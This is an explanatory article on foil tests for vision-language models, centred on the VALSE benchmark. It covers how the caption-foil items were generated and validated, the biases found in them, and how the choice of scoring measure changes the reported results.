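# Testing whether vision-language models ground language in images: VALSE and related foil tests

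## What a foil test asks of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both an image and text as input. A foil test gives the model an image and two sentences that differ only in a word or phrase. One sentence, the caption, is true of the image, and the other, the foil, is false. The test checks whether the model can tell them apart. For example, the benchmark *VALSE* (Vision And Language Structured Evaluation; Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2022) pairs a picture that contains no animals with the caption "There are no animals shown" and the foil "There are animals shown".

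Both sentences mention animals and the picture has none, so a model cannot tell them apart by matching nouns to objects. A person would look for an animal, find none, and connect that absence with the word "no". Grounding is this kind of link between a word or construction and whatever in the image makes it true or false. A right answer seems to require grounding, although a model that guesses has an even chance of being right on any single item.

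VALSE is also a zero-shot test, so the models receive no training on its task or items. Any ability they show must come from their earlier training, which works differently for different types of model.

### How the models combine image and text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described CLIP, which consists of two separate networks called encoders. One turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other turns the sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP's image-text matching score is the cosine similarity of the two:

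s(I, T) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image vector and v is the sentence vector, and the score is highest when they point in the same direction. The model processes the image and sentence separately until it computes this score, so the sentence vector must already encode the difference between "no animals" and "animals" in a form that can affect the score.

Other models combine the two inputs much earlier. In *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), an object detector first supplies vectors for 36 objects in the image, and the sentence is converted into a series of word vectors. The network then uses cross-attention. For each word, it scores every object, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the object vectors to update the word's vector. It updates each object's vector from the word vectors in the same way. After five such layers, a classifier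 outputs the probability that the sentence and the image match. ViLBERT has a similar structure, with separate streams for images and text, while VisualBERT puts words and image regions into a single sequence and applies attention across all of it.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed ALBEF, a model that combines both designs. It has separate encoders for image and text, whose vectors can be compared directly, as in CLIP. A network on top of these encoders then combines image and text through cross-attention and ends in a classifier that predicts whether they match.

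In generative models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, an image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a connecting network converts these into the kind of vector that a language model normally receives for words. The language model then continues the sequence with text. These models have no built-in score for how well an image and a sentence match.

### Why matching models need no new training

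CLIP, LXMERT, ViLBERT and ALBEF all learned to judge whether an image and a text belong together. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. In a batch of N pairs there are N true pairings and N² − N false ones, and training raises the similarity of the former and lowers that of the latter. For image i, the quantity to minimise is

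−log [ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every text in the batch and τ is a learned scaling factor. A matching term does the same for each text across all images. This is contrastive training. LXMERT's version is simpler: half of the time, Tan and Bansal replaced the sentence with one from another image and trained a classifier to detect the swap.

In a foil test, the model uses this ability to score the image with the caption and again with the foil, and the tester compares the two scores. Radford and colleagues had already classified images in the same way, by scoring each one against sentences such as "A photo of a dog" for every category in a dataset. They also broadened the term "zero-shot", which in computer vision usually refers to object categories absent from training, to cover entire datasets that the model had not trained on. A zero-shot test in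 this broader sense can still use familiar kinds of images. LXMERT's training images come partly from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions, and most of VALSE's images also come from COCO.

### What random mismatches leave untaught

The false pairs are usually too easy to detect. Suppose an image shows a cat on a table and the false sentence, taken from another image, describes a tennis match. A model can detect the mismatch from the nouns alone. To learn the difference between "on" and "underneath", it would need false sentences that keep the cat and the table and change only the preposition, but captions drawn at random seldom do this. They also seldom change only a number, such as "four" to "six".

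Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, tested the same models on both kinds of mismatch, and the scores differed widely. When the false sentence was random, CLIP, LXMERT and three versions of ALBEF ranked the true COCO caption higher in more than 99% of cases. On VALSE and a sample from an older noun-replacement test, CLIP averaged 64.0%, LXMERT 59.6% and the three ALBEFs between 66.0% and 73.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A fourth ALBEF, further trained on question answering, lost its matching ability in that training and did badly on both.

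Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, looked for the cause in the training objective. Contrastive training teaches a model to retrieve the right text for an image and the right image for a text. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them, and measured retrieval again. Most models performed only slightly worse. If a model can retrieve well from shuffled captions, it can reach a low training loss without learning much about word order or who does what to whom. This remains a hypothesis about training, because the experiment tested already trained models on smaller datasets, but it is consistent with the gap between models' performance on random captions and on foils.

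Better mismatches are one possible remedy. According to *GRIT-VLP* (2022), a paper on how to assemble training batches, the quality of the negative (mismatched) pair determines how effective the matching task is. Li and colleagues had earlier tried to improve these pairs with ALBEF. For each image, they drew a false caption from the same batch, with a higher chance of choosing captions that the model already rated as similar. But even the closest wrong caption in a batch of 512 will usually differ in more than a preposition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues doubted that selecting similar pairs is enough. In their two-way test, BLIP, a later model trained with this kind of selection, scored 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs.

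They then wrote the mismatches themselves by swapping nouns, adjectives or verb phrases within a caption, and added similar images to each batch. After further training on COCO with these additions, CLIP's score for telling apart pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the ..." rose from 63% to 81%. The choice of mismatches clearly affects the score, but the gain is harder to interpret as better grounding, because the test swaps parts of a sentence much as the new training captions did.

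### The first version: one wrong noun

The foil test predates most of these models. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues took captions from COCO and replaced one noun in each with another from the same broad category, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle" or "dog" for "bird". They replaced a noun only if more than one of the image's captions mentioned the object, and they excluded replacements naming objects that the COCO annotators had marked as present in the image. From the remaining candidates, they kept the foil to which an automatic captioning system assigned the highest probability. This produced 297,268 pairs of caption and foil for 97,847 images.

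In three tasks, a model had to classify a sentence as correct or foil, locate the wrong word in a foil, and, given the wrong word, choose the right noun from a list. Shekhar and colleagues tested two networks built for visual question answering (answering written questions about a picture), LSTM + norm I and HieCoAtt, which applies attention to both the words and the image. They trained both networks to classify captions and foils, using different noun replacements in training and testing. They also adapted a captioning model, IC-Wang, by checking whether changing one word could make a sentence more probable under the model. For comparison, three people judged each of 984 image-sentence pairs.

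| Accuracy (%) | Classify, all sentences | Classify, foils only | Locate wrong word | Correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 1.4 |
| Text-only network | 55.6 | 25.0 | – | – |
| LSTM + norm I | 63.3 | 34.5 | 24.3 | 4.7 |
| HieCoAtt | 64.1 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 4.2 |
| IC-Wang | 42.2 | 45.4 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| People (majority of three) | 92.9 | 94.5 | 97.0 | – |

The question-answering networks accepted almost two thirds of the foils as correct descriptions. Their overall scores look better because they also accepted about 92% of the true captions. Errors were more frequent when the two nouns were close in meaning, and when either noun was common in the dataset. IC-Wang probably led in correction because it is a captioning model, and captioning models are designed to fill in missing words. The human figure for locating the error covers only the foils that people had already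 recognised as foils, and there is no human figure for correction.

Shekhar and colleagues took the text-only network's low score as evidence that the wording alone revealed little about whether a caption was a foil. Later analyses of word frequencies in the dataset contradicted this.

### From nouns to constructions

A noun foil mostly tests whether a model recognises objects. VALSE keeps the format but moves the error to other parts of the sentence. It has a separate test, called a "piece", for each of six linguistic phenomena, and some pieces contain several datasets, called "instruments".

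| Piece | Caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown. | There are animals shown. |
| Plurality | A small copper vase with some flowers in it. | A small copper vase with exactly one flower in it. |
| Counting | There are four zebras. | There are six zebras. |
| Spatial relations | A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table. | A cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table. |
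| Actions | A man shouts at a woman. | A woman shouts at a man. |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No. | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? Yes. |

The two sentences in the actions example contain exactly the same words, so a model that ignored word order could not tell them apart. For the coreference item, a model must connect "they" with the buffalos and then judge their surroundings.

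The other change was to drop training on foils. A network trained on nearly 200,000 foils may learn what foils look like, and its score then reflects both that and what it has learned about images. Parcalabescu and colleagues wanted to test what models had learned from pretraining alone. The drawback is that a low zero-shot score can mean either that the model has not learned the distinction or that its matching score does not reflect it.

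### Answering without the image

A high score is also ambiguous, as researchers first found in visual question answering, where a model can do fairly well by learning which answers usually follow which questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in the first version of VQA, a widely used dataset for that task, "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the questions that begin with "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time gives 87% accuracy.

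Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, described systems that overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions, whatever the objects were. The researchers rearranged the dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. The accuracy of one popular network, SAN, fell from 55.9% to 26.9% overall, and from 33.5% to 11.3% on questions with numerical answers. Even before the change, SAN had scored less than eight points higher than a network that saw only the questions.

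Parcalabescu and colleagues use the term unimodal collapse for this reliance on a single input, text or image, in a task that requires both. A model could in principle rely on either, but a foil test that compares two sentences is mainly vulnerable to reliance on text. The caption and foil share the same image, so a model that used only the image would have no basis for ranking one above the other. But a model could still choose the more ordinary sentence from the text alone, rejecting an odd foil such as VALSE's "A ball throws a tennis player."

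## How the VALSE items were built and checked

For each phenomenon, Parcalabescu and colleagues designed a foiling function, an automatic procedure that takes a true caption, finds the expression that carries the phenomenon and changes it. One resulting foil is "A ball throws a tennis player." They consider an item (an image with its caption and foil) valid if the foil differs minimally from the caption, the foil is false of the image, and independent judges agree that only the caption describes the image.

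A valid item can still be a poor test if its wording gives away the answer. This can happen through distributional bias, where some words appear more often in foils than in captions, or the reverse. It can also happen through plausibility bias, where the foil sounds less likely than its caption even without the image, as with the ball and the tennis player. For phenomena such as existence and counting, Parcalabescu and colleagues thought it was safe to create foils with a simple rule, such as adding "no" or changing a number. For prepositions and verbs, they used language models to suggest replacements that would keep the foils plausible.

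| Piece | Instrument | Source | Edit | Candidates | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Existential quantifiers | Visual7W | Add or remove "no" | 534 | 505 |
| Plurality | Semantic number | COCO | Singular to plural, or the reverse | 1,000 | 851 |
| Counting | Balanced | Visual7W | Change the number | 1,000 | 868 |
| Counting | Small numbers | Visual7W | Change the number | 1,000 | 900 |
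| Counting | Adversarial | Visual7W | Change the number | 756 | 691 |
| Relations | Prepositions | COCO | Replace the preposition | 614 | 535 |
| Actions | Replacement | SWiG | Replace the verb | 779 | 648 |
| Actions | Actant swap | SWiG | Swap the participants | 1,042 | 949 |
| Coreference | Standard | VisDial, training set | Swap "yes" and "no" | 916 | 708 |
| Coreference | Clean | VisDial, validation set | Swap "yes" and "no" | 141 | 104 |

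The six pieces contain 6,759 valid items, and a sample from the older noun test, *FOIL it!*, adds another 943. Parcalabescu and colleagues' overview of the benchmark gives 1,633 items for actions, but the two instruments have 648 and 949, which add up to 1,597. Someone probably swapped two digits, since 684 and 949 make 1,633. The appendix confirms 648, which is 83.2% of the 779 candidates, as printed there. The overall total of 7,702 is also correct only with that number.

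### Existence

The existence items come from Visual7W, a dataset of questions and answers about images. The foiling function turns the question "How many animals are shown?" and its answer, 0, into the statement "There are 0 animals shown". Replacing the number with "no" gives the caption, "There are no animals shown", and deleting it gives the foil, "There are animals shown". When the answer is one or more, the caption and foil are swapped.

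Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, counted 256 items with "no" in the caption and 249 with "no" in the foil. This balance matters because image descriptions usually mention what is visible, so a model may have learned to prefer positive statements. A model that always chose the sentence without "no" would score 49.3%.

If "no" is in the foil, the object is in the picture and a model only has to find it once, but if "no" is in the caption, the model must rule out the object everywhere in the image. Quantmeyer and colleagues suggested this difference as a possible reason why CLIP's text encoder processes the two kinds of item somewhat differently, but they called the explanation speculative.

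They also criticised the existence items themselves. Among items whose object is in the picture, CLIP preferred the caption more strongly when the object was larger (a correlation of 0.32). When they excluded items whose object filled less than a tenth of the image (43% of them), CLIP chose correctly in 85% of the rest. Longer sentences also tended to get lower scores, because one added word changes a long sentence's vector less. Gatt, who also co-wrote VALSE, and the other two argued that the more such features explain the score, the less it indicates about linguistic understanding. They acknowledged that the correlations are too weak to settle the matter, but a wrong answer on an existence item may mean that the model missed a small object rather than misread "no".

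*ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023), a later set of foil tests for video that shares some authors with VALSE, partly remedies this. Unlike VALSE, it pairs each main test with an easier proficiency test, which in several cases checks whether the model can identify the objects that the sentence mentions. If a model fails the easier test but passes the main one, its success may be accidental.

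### Plurality

For plurality, the foiling function changes one noun phrase in a COCO caption from singular to plural or the reverse. It also adjusts the verb and any later expression that refers to the same thing to match.

This edit alone would often produce a true sentence. A vase with some flowers in it also has a flower in it, so "a flower" is not a proper foil for "flowers". Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore wrote "exactly one flower". But if "exactly one" appeared only in foils, a model could learn to reject the phrase without looking at the image, so they edited the captions as well. In both captions and foils, they marked every singular phrase with "exactly one" or "a single" and every plural phrase with "some" or "a number of". Half of the 1,000 candidates change singular to plural, and the other half change plural to singular.

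The resulting sentences are both slightly unnatural, such as "Exactly one row of motorcycles parked together" and its plural counterpart. The piece tests whether a model can tell one thing from several, but it cannot isolate the grammatical plural. The quantifier always agrees with the noun, so a model could rely on "single" and "some" and ignore the noun's ending. Some items are also hard for reasons unrelated to language. One caption reads "Two young men playing frisbee at night on a number of sports fields", and its foil puts them on exactly one. To choose correctly, a model has to tell where one field ends and another begins in a night photograph.

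### Counting

The counting items also come from the "how many" questions in Visual7W. The foil replaces the correct number with another, so "There are exactly 8 horses" becomes "There are exactly 5 horses". The three counting instruments differ only in which numbers they use.

In the balanced instrument, Parcalabescu and colleagues limited how often each number could occur and gave captions and foils similar distributions of numbers, so a model gains little by favouring common numbers. The small-number instrument uses only 0 to 3 in both captions and foils. It is a sanity check, because models have probably seen many examples of these numbers in training.

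In the adversarial counting instrument, every caption has a number of 4 or more and every foil has a number from 0 to 3. Small numbers are more common in text, so a model biased toward common numbers will choose the foil. Kesen and colleagues later used the same idea to test counting of repeated actions in videos.

Because the two ranges are separate, a model that always chose the larger number would score 100% on the adversarial items without seeing an image, and one that always chose the smaller number would score zero. A high score is therefore informative only if the model also does well on the balanced instrument, where either strategy should give roughly 50%. Many adversarial items can also be answered with an estimate instead of an exact count. Telling four snowboarders from one, for example, is easier than telling six motorcycles from seven, another published example.

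In the best counting items, the image conflicts with general knowledge. One caption describes a clock with exactly 9 Roman numerals, and the foil changes the number to 12. A model that relied on what clocks usually look like would get this item wrong.

### Spatial relations, and one item's path through the filters

The relations piece went through the most filters. The item about the cat and the pocket knife shows how they work.

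The process starts with a caption from COCO's 2017 validation set, for example "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table." The foiling function finds a sequence of one or more prepositions, such as "on" or "out of", and hides it. SpanBERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, then proposes replacements of one to three words. Parcalabescu and colleagues preferred it to BERT, an older model of the same kind, because BERT predicts each missing word separately, while SpanBERT's predictions take into account how the words fit together. From SpanBERT's top suggestions, the function keeps the highest-ranked one that differs from the original and occurs as a preposition sequence elsewhere in the captions, which in this example is "underneath".

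The new sentence then gets a grammaticality score from GRUEN, a tool for rating machine-written text. Only foils that score at least 0.8 continue.

Parcalabescu and colleagues next checked the foils' meaning using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither. They used ALBERT, a language model trained on this task, to label how each caption related to its foil. If the caption entails the foil, the foil is also true of the image and cannot serve as a foil. Their slides about the benchmark give the example "The greenhouse has many plants", which entails that the greenhouse has some plants but contradicts that it has a single plant, so only the second statement can be a foil. If the label is neutral, only the image can settle whether the foil is true. For relations and plurality, they kept only contradictions, so ALBERT must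 have labelled a cat playing underneath a table as contradicting a cat playing on it.

They checked the labels by hand on small samples. For plurality, with 60 pairs, they found no errors among the contradictions, 11% among the neutral pairs and 33% among the entailments. For relations, they reported two errors in 30, which is 6.7%. The paper gives "0.06%", apparently because they cut the proportion 0.067 to 0.06 and added a percent sign. The label is still fairly reliable, but a 6.7% error rate is a good reason to have people check the items afterwards.

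Before that step, the researchers tried to keep the prepositions balanced. For a pair that changed "on" to "underneath", they also included one that changed "underneath" to "on", if it existed. This left 614 candidates. Three annotators then compared the two sentences in each pair with the picture, and 535 items passed, including the cat example.

None of these steps measures how plausible the scene described in the foil is. SpanBERT's suggestions should help, but even the best usable one may be implausible. In a random sample that Parcalabescu and colleagues published, an airplane is "letting in white smoke" instead of letting it off, and three giraffes are "banding up" instead of down to drink water (the caption also misspells "bending"). A reader can reject both foils without seeing the images. The foils also don't really test spatial relations, because "off" and "down" belong to the verbs.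 Parcalabescu and colleagues acknowledged that rare combinations of nouns and prepositions cause plausibility problems, and language models that see only the text score well above chance on this piece.

In *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023) give evidence on what the remaining items measure. They tested ALBEF and X-VLM, a related model that also learns to locate objects, every 10,000 training steps and compared the scores with those on VSR, a benchmark that covers 65 spatial relations. Scores on VALSE's relations piece had a correlation of 0.75 with average VSR scores. The correlation was strongest for "on", "in", "inside", "by" and "on top of", close to zero for "across from" and "parallel to", and negative for "below" and "toward". A good score on the VALSE piece may therefore mean mostly that a model can handle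 support and containment. The figures for single relations are noisy, though, since even VSR's own development and test sets gave inconsistent results for many of them.

### Actions

For the actions piece, Parcalabescu and colleagues generated captions from image labels instead of using captions written by people. The labels come from SWiG, a set of images each labelled with one of 504 verbs and with the participants in the action. For an image of shouting, the labels might give a man as the one who shouts and a woman as the one he shouts at. SimpleNLG, a program that builds sentences by grammatical rules, turned these labels into "A man shouts at a woman."

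In the replacement instrument, BERT generates a different verb. The verb must also occur in SWiG, since words that appeared only in foils would reveal them, and it must be about as frequent in captions as in foils. It may be an antonym of the original verb, but not a synonym or a more general or more specific term, as listed in WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. This gives pairs such as "A figure climbs the stairs" and "A figure descends the stairs".

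Verbs are difficult to foil because several can be true of one scene. Parcalabescu and colleagues give the example of a mother who scolds her son. Replacing "scolds" with "encourages" contradicts the caption, so it makes a good foil. "Talks to" follows from the caption and is therefore true. "Camps with" might be true or false, depending on the picture. The entailment filter should have separated these cases, but on verbs it labelled too many good foils as entailed, with an error rate of up to 97.1% for that label. The researchers dropped the filter for this piece and relied on the annotators. Some of the remaining items depend more on interpretation than on anything visible, such as whether an old man "coaches" or "bothers" people.

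Replacement items seem to measure verb recognition. Bugliarello and colleagues found that, during training, scores on these items correlated at 0.55 with scores on the verb part of SVO-Probes, a test in which the sentence stays the same and the image changes.

The actant swap keeps the verb and exchanges the participants, so caption and foil contain nearly the same words in a different order. Parcalabescu and colleagues say the words are the same and that this instrument therefore cannot have distributional bias. In the sample item they published with the data, the caption is "A man exercises his torso" and the foil is "A torso exercises for a man," which drops "his" and adds "for." In other items, articles or verb endings change.

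Implausible foils are a bigger problem. When both participants are people, as in the shouting example, either order makes sense, so a model must use the image to tell who is doing what. But the function also produces "A prize unveils people" and "A clothing drools over the baby". A model can reject these without the image if it has learned that prizes and clothes do not act. Such items can still expose a weak model, but a correct answer to one is not evidence of grounding.

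Kesen and colleagues designed the swap in *ViLMA* around human actors. In one example, a policeman holds a blond man against a wall, and the foil reverses the roles. Both sentences are possible, although a reader would probably guess the right one.

Bugliarello and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.13) between scores on the actant swap and on the subject part of SVO-Probes. The SVO-Probes items change who or what is in the picture, so a model can solve them by recognising the participants, whereas the actant swap keeps the same participants in both sentences. The low correlation is consistent with the swap measuring roles, but also with it mainly measuring how sensible the sentences are.

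### Coreference

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "a woman" and a later "she". The coreference items come from VisDial, a collection of conversations in which one person asks another about a picture. Each item has the picture's caption, a question with a pronoun, and the answer "yes" or "no". The foil has the opposite answer, and half of the correct answers are "yes". The clean instrument draws on VisDial's validation set, so testers can use it on models trained on VisDial.

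Parcalabescu and colleagues called coreference arguably the hardest phenomenon to foil. Changing the pronoun would often make the text incoherent, as when a woman drives a motorcycle and the question is whether "he" wears a helmet. Replacing the pronoun with a noun would remove the coreference, so they kept the question and changed the answer.

The pronoun and antecedent are therefore the same in both sentences, and only the answer differs. An item requires a choice of antecedent only if the text offers at least two candidates and the answer depends on which one is meant. "A man stands next to a boy. Is he wearing a hat?" would meet this condition if only one of them wore a hat. None of the six examples illustrated in the VALSE paper meets it. One example has a single skateboarding man who might wear a helmet, and another has a single group of buffalos that might be in a zoo. In a third,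 sunflowers stand in a vase and the question is "Is it inside?" The answer is the same whether "it" means the vase or the whole scene. In a fourth, the question repeats the noun, as in "Is it a big hot dog?"

A model can answer items like these by ignoring the pronoun and looking for a helmet. It still needs to understand the question, inspect the image and connect "yes" or "no" with what it finds, so the item is a reasonable test of visual question answering. We cannot tell from six examples how many of the 812 items are of this kind, but the selection rule does not exclude them, because it checks only whether a pronoun is present.

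Studies of VisDial suggest that questions answerable from the image alone are common. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, showed crowd-workers the image and one question without the preceding conversation. On the 885 questions where at least two of three workers agreed, they said they could confidently answer 67% from the image alone and needed the conversation for only 11%. *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reported that about 80% of 1,000 questions could be answered from the image. Both samples include questions without pronouns, so the share among VALSE's items may be lower. But Agarwal and colleagues also noted that pronouns in VisDial often refer to nothing, as in "Is it sunny?", and a rule that looks only for pronouns would accept such questions.

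The text can also provide clues to the answer. In *Visual Dialog* (2016), which introduced the dataset, people who could not see the image chose the right answer more often after reading the earlier conversation than with the question alone. The even split between "yes" and "no" prevents a model from succeeding by always giving the same answer, but it does not remove these clues.

A wrong answer is equally hard to interpret, because a model could fail a VALSE item for reasons unrelated to coreference. For example, *Modeling Coreference Relations in Visual Dialog* (2022) describes a model that answered no to the question "Is there a fence around it?" The model's attention linked "it" to the correct noun, "court", but linked "fence" to the wrong part of the image. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of how a model resolves a pronoun, however.

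Pronoun resolution can also be tested by asking a model for the antecedent. The VisPro dataset, from *What You See is What You Get* (2019), does this for VisDial conversations. It scores models on whether they link each pronoun to the right expression, and it separates pronouns whose antecedent appears in the conversation from those that refer to something visible only in the picture. This measures resolution directly, but unlike VALSE's format, it requires annotated antecedents and a model that can output them.

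Bugliarello and colleagues observed that coreference scores fluctuated throughout training, and they concluded that models cannot properly learn coreference. The small test sets may contribute to the fluctuation. On the 104 clean items, a model that guesses at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs.

### What the annotators checked

Parcalabescu and colleagues submitted every candidate, including the *FOIL it!* sample, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first ran a trial on items they had annotated themselves and selected 63 people who preferred the caption to the foil at least 70% of the time.

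Three of these annotators judged each item. They saw the image and both sentences, with the differing words in bold, and did not know which sentence was the caption. They could mark the first sentence, the second, both, or neither as accurate, or say they could not tell. An item passed if at least two of the three marked only the caption as accurate.

Of 8,782 candidates, 7,702 (87.7%) passed. The pass rate was highest for existence (94.6%) and lowest for the clean coreference instrument (73.8%), although the paper's text gives a minimum of 77.3%. People probably disagree on questions such as whether a hot dog is big.

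All three annotators chose the caption for 5,668 items. That is 64.5% of all candidates and 73.6% of the items that passed, though Parcalabescu and colleagues report the second figure as the share of items overall. Among the relations items that passed, annotators were unanimous on only 60%. For the other 40%, one annotator thought the foil was also acceptable, thought the caption was not acceptable, or could not decide.

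They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed among annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if they answered at random with the same overall frequencies. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the valid items, alpha averaged 0.42 across the instruments and ranged from 0.23 for relations to 0.64 for existence.

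Parcalabescu and colleagues warned against reading these figures as a limit on how well people, and therefore models, could do on VALSE. Alpha measures whether annotators agree with each other, not how often they are right. The annotators also chose among five possible answers, while a model tested on the benchmark only has to prefer one of two sentences. An annotator who found both sentences acceptable but the caption slightly better could not record that preference. Some annotators judged fewer than five items while others judged many, which makes alpha harder to interpret.

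The pass rate does not work as a human score either. The benchmark keeps only items on which a majority chose the caption, so a majority vote of the same annotators would score 100% on it. The published counts imply that 91.2% of the individual votes on valid items went to the caption alone. The selection raises this figure and the extra answer options lower it, so it is at best a rough indication of human performance. A proper human score would require new people to do the same two-way task as the models.

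The released files contain the rejected candidates along with the valid items, so Parcalabescu and colleagues ask users to keep only those with at least two votes for the caption. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 17 benchmarks, lists VALSE's size as 8,782, the number of items before validation. Anyone who tests a model on all of these includes more than a thousand items for which most annotators did not endorse the answer counted as correct.

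### How much bias remained

Removing items could have upset the balance of words between captions and foils. To check this, Parcalabescu and colleagues compared the frequencies of the words and phrases that differ between the two, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(f ‖ c) = √( [KL(f ‖ m) + KL(c ‖ m)] / 2 )

In this formula, f and c are the frequency distributions for foils and captions, and m is their average. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

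The values hardly changed after validation, so the annotators' choices did not introduce a new imbalance. However, the values vary widely. They are low for balanced counting (0.08), coreference (0.08 in both instruments) and relations (0.11). Adversarial counting has the maximum value of 1 by design, but action replacement (0.47), existence (0.63) and plurality (0.77) also exceed the 0.43 for the *FOIL it!* sample.

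Small numbers probably explain part of this. The plurality items contain 704 different phrases in 851 pairs, so most phrases occur too rarely to appear in both captions and foils. The value for existence is harder to explain, since "no" appears almost equally often in captions and foils. It may depend on which words were counted as the edit. The measure does not support a general claim that VALSE's vocabulary is balanced.

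Plausibility bias is the more serious weakness. Udandarao and colleagues used a language model to calculate the log-probabilities of each caption and its foil, then subtracted the foil's from the caption's. If the two kinds of sentence were equally likely, the average difference would be close to zero. Of the twelve benchmarks they measured, VALSE was among the six with the largest differences. They attributed such gaps to the common practice of pairing real captions with artificial foils, and recommended taking both from the same source. They also warned against relying on a single model to filter out bad foils. SugarCREPE, a later benchmark, had used such filters, but other language models could still pick out many of its captions without the images.

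The advice about sources fits VALSE's relations piece, where people wrote the captions and SpanBERT generated the changes. It does not address the actant swap, where SimpleNLG generated both sentences from the same labels but the foils are still less plausible. One foil, for example, has a prize unveiling a person. Udandarao and colleagues also recommended tests in which a model must match several captions to several images. For the man and woman shouting, a second photograph with the roles reversed would make each sentence true of one image, so neither would have an advantage from its wording. No photograph could show a prize unveiling a person, so items like that would have to be removed.

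## How answers are scored, and how scoring changes the result

For each VALSE item, a matching model produces two numbers, one for the caption and one for the foil. Testers can turn these numbers into a result in several ways, and a model that does well by one measure can do no better than guessing by another. Suppose that a model outputs the probability that an image and a sentence match, and that the tester takes any score above 0.5 to mean that the model calls the sentence true. Here are invented scores for four items:

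| Item | Caption score | Foil score | Caption ranked higher? | Caption called true? | Foil called false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.61 | No | Yes | No |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of items on which the caption scores higher than its own foil. Here that is three out of four, or 75%. This measure does not use the 0.5 threshold.

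Three other measures depend on the threshold. Caption accuracy is the share of captions that the model classifies as true (75%), and foil accuracy is the share of foils that it classifies as false (25%). Single-sentence accuracy is the share of all eight sentences that it classifies correctly (50%). This is the mean of caption and foil accuracy because there are as many captions as foils. Parcalabescu and colleagues also report the smaller of those two figures, here 25%, to identify models that do well on one kind of sentence but poorly on the other.

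The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), compares every caption with every foil, including the foils of other images:

AUROC = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [s(Iᵢ, cᵢ) > s(Iⱼ, fⱼ)]

Here cᵢ is the caption of image i, fⱼ is the foil of image j, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The caption with a score of 0.92 outscores all four foils, the one with 0.66 outscores three, and the other two outscore one each, so captions score higher in 9 of 16 comparisons, or 56%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen caption outscores a randomly chosen foil, and a model that guesses gets about 50%.

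### VALSE's "precision"

Parcalabescu and colleagues call caption accuracy "precision" and foil accuracy "foil precision". Precision normally means the share of true sentences among those a model calls true. The model in the example calls six sentences true and three of them are, so its precision in the usual sense is 50%, not 75%. VALSE's appendix also equates its two figures with "positive predictive value" and "negative predictive value", which are the shares of a model's "true" and "false" answers that are correct. But it describes the figures as the proportions of captions and foils that the model identifies correctly, and the published numbers fit that description. On existence, for example, LXMERT has 41.6% for captions and 70.1% for foils, and its single-sentence accuracy of 55.8% is the mean of the two.

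The same check reveals a misprint in ViLBERT's single-sentence accuracy on existence. The tables give 2.4%, but the caption and foil figures of 56.8% and 47.9% imply about 52.4%. The paper's discussion also twice wrongly links a tendency to predict a match with a high foil figure, when that tendency would produce a high caption figure and a low foil figure.

The appendix's formula for pairwise accuracy counts a tie as a success, whereas the results table's caption says the true caption must score strictly higher than the foil. This makes little difference for models with finely graded scores, but a model that gave every sentence the same score would get 100% by the first rule and 0% by the second. Counting each tie as half a success would give it 50%, an appropriate score for a model that can't distinguish captions from foils.

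### What each measure can hide

A model that calls every sentence true has a caption accuracy of 100%, a foil accuracy of 0% and a single-sentence accuracy of 50%. Its pairwise accuracy could be anything, because that depends only on whether each caption scores higher than its foil. ViLBERT comes close to this on spatial relations. It accepted 98.3% of the captions and rejected only 1.5% of the foils, yet its pairwise accuracy was 57.2%.

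Pairwise accuracy is therefore a good test of whether a model's score responds to a distinction, but it does not establish whether the model would notice a false sentence shown alone. In the example, pairwise accuracy is 75% although the model does not judge both sentences correctly on any item. The measure also ignores the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5.

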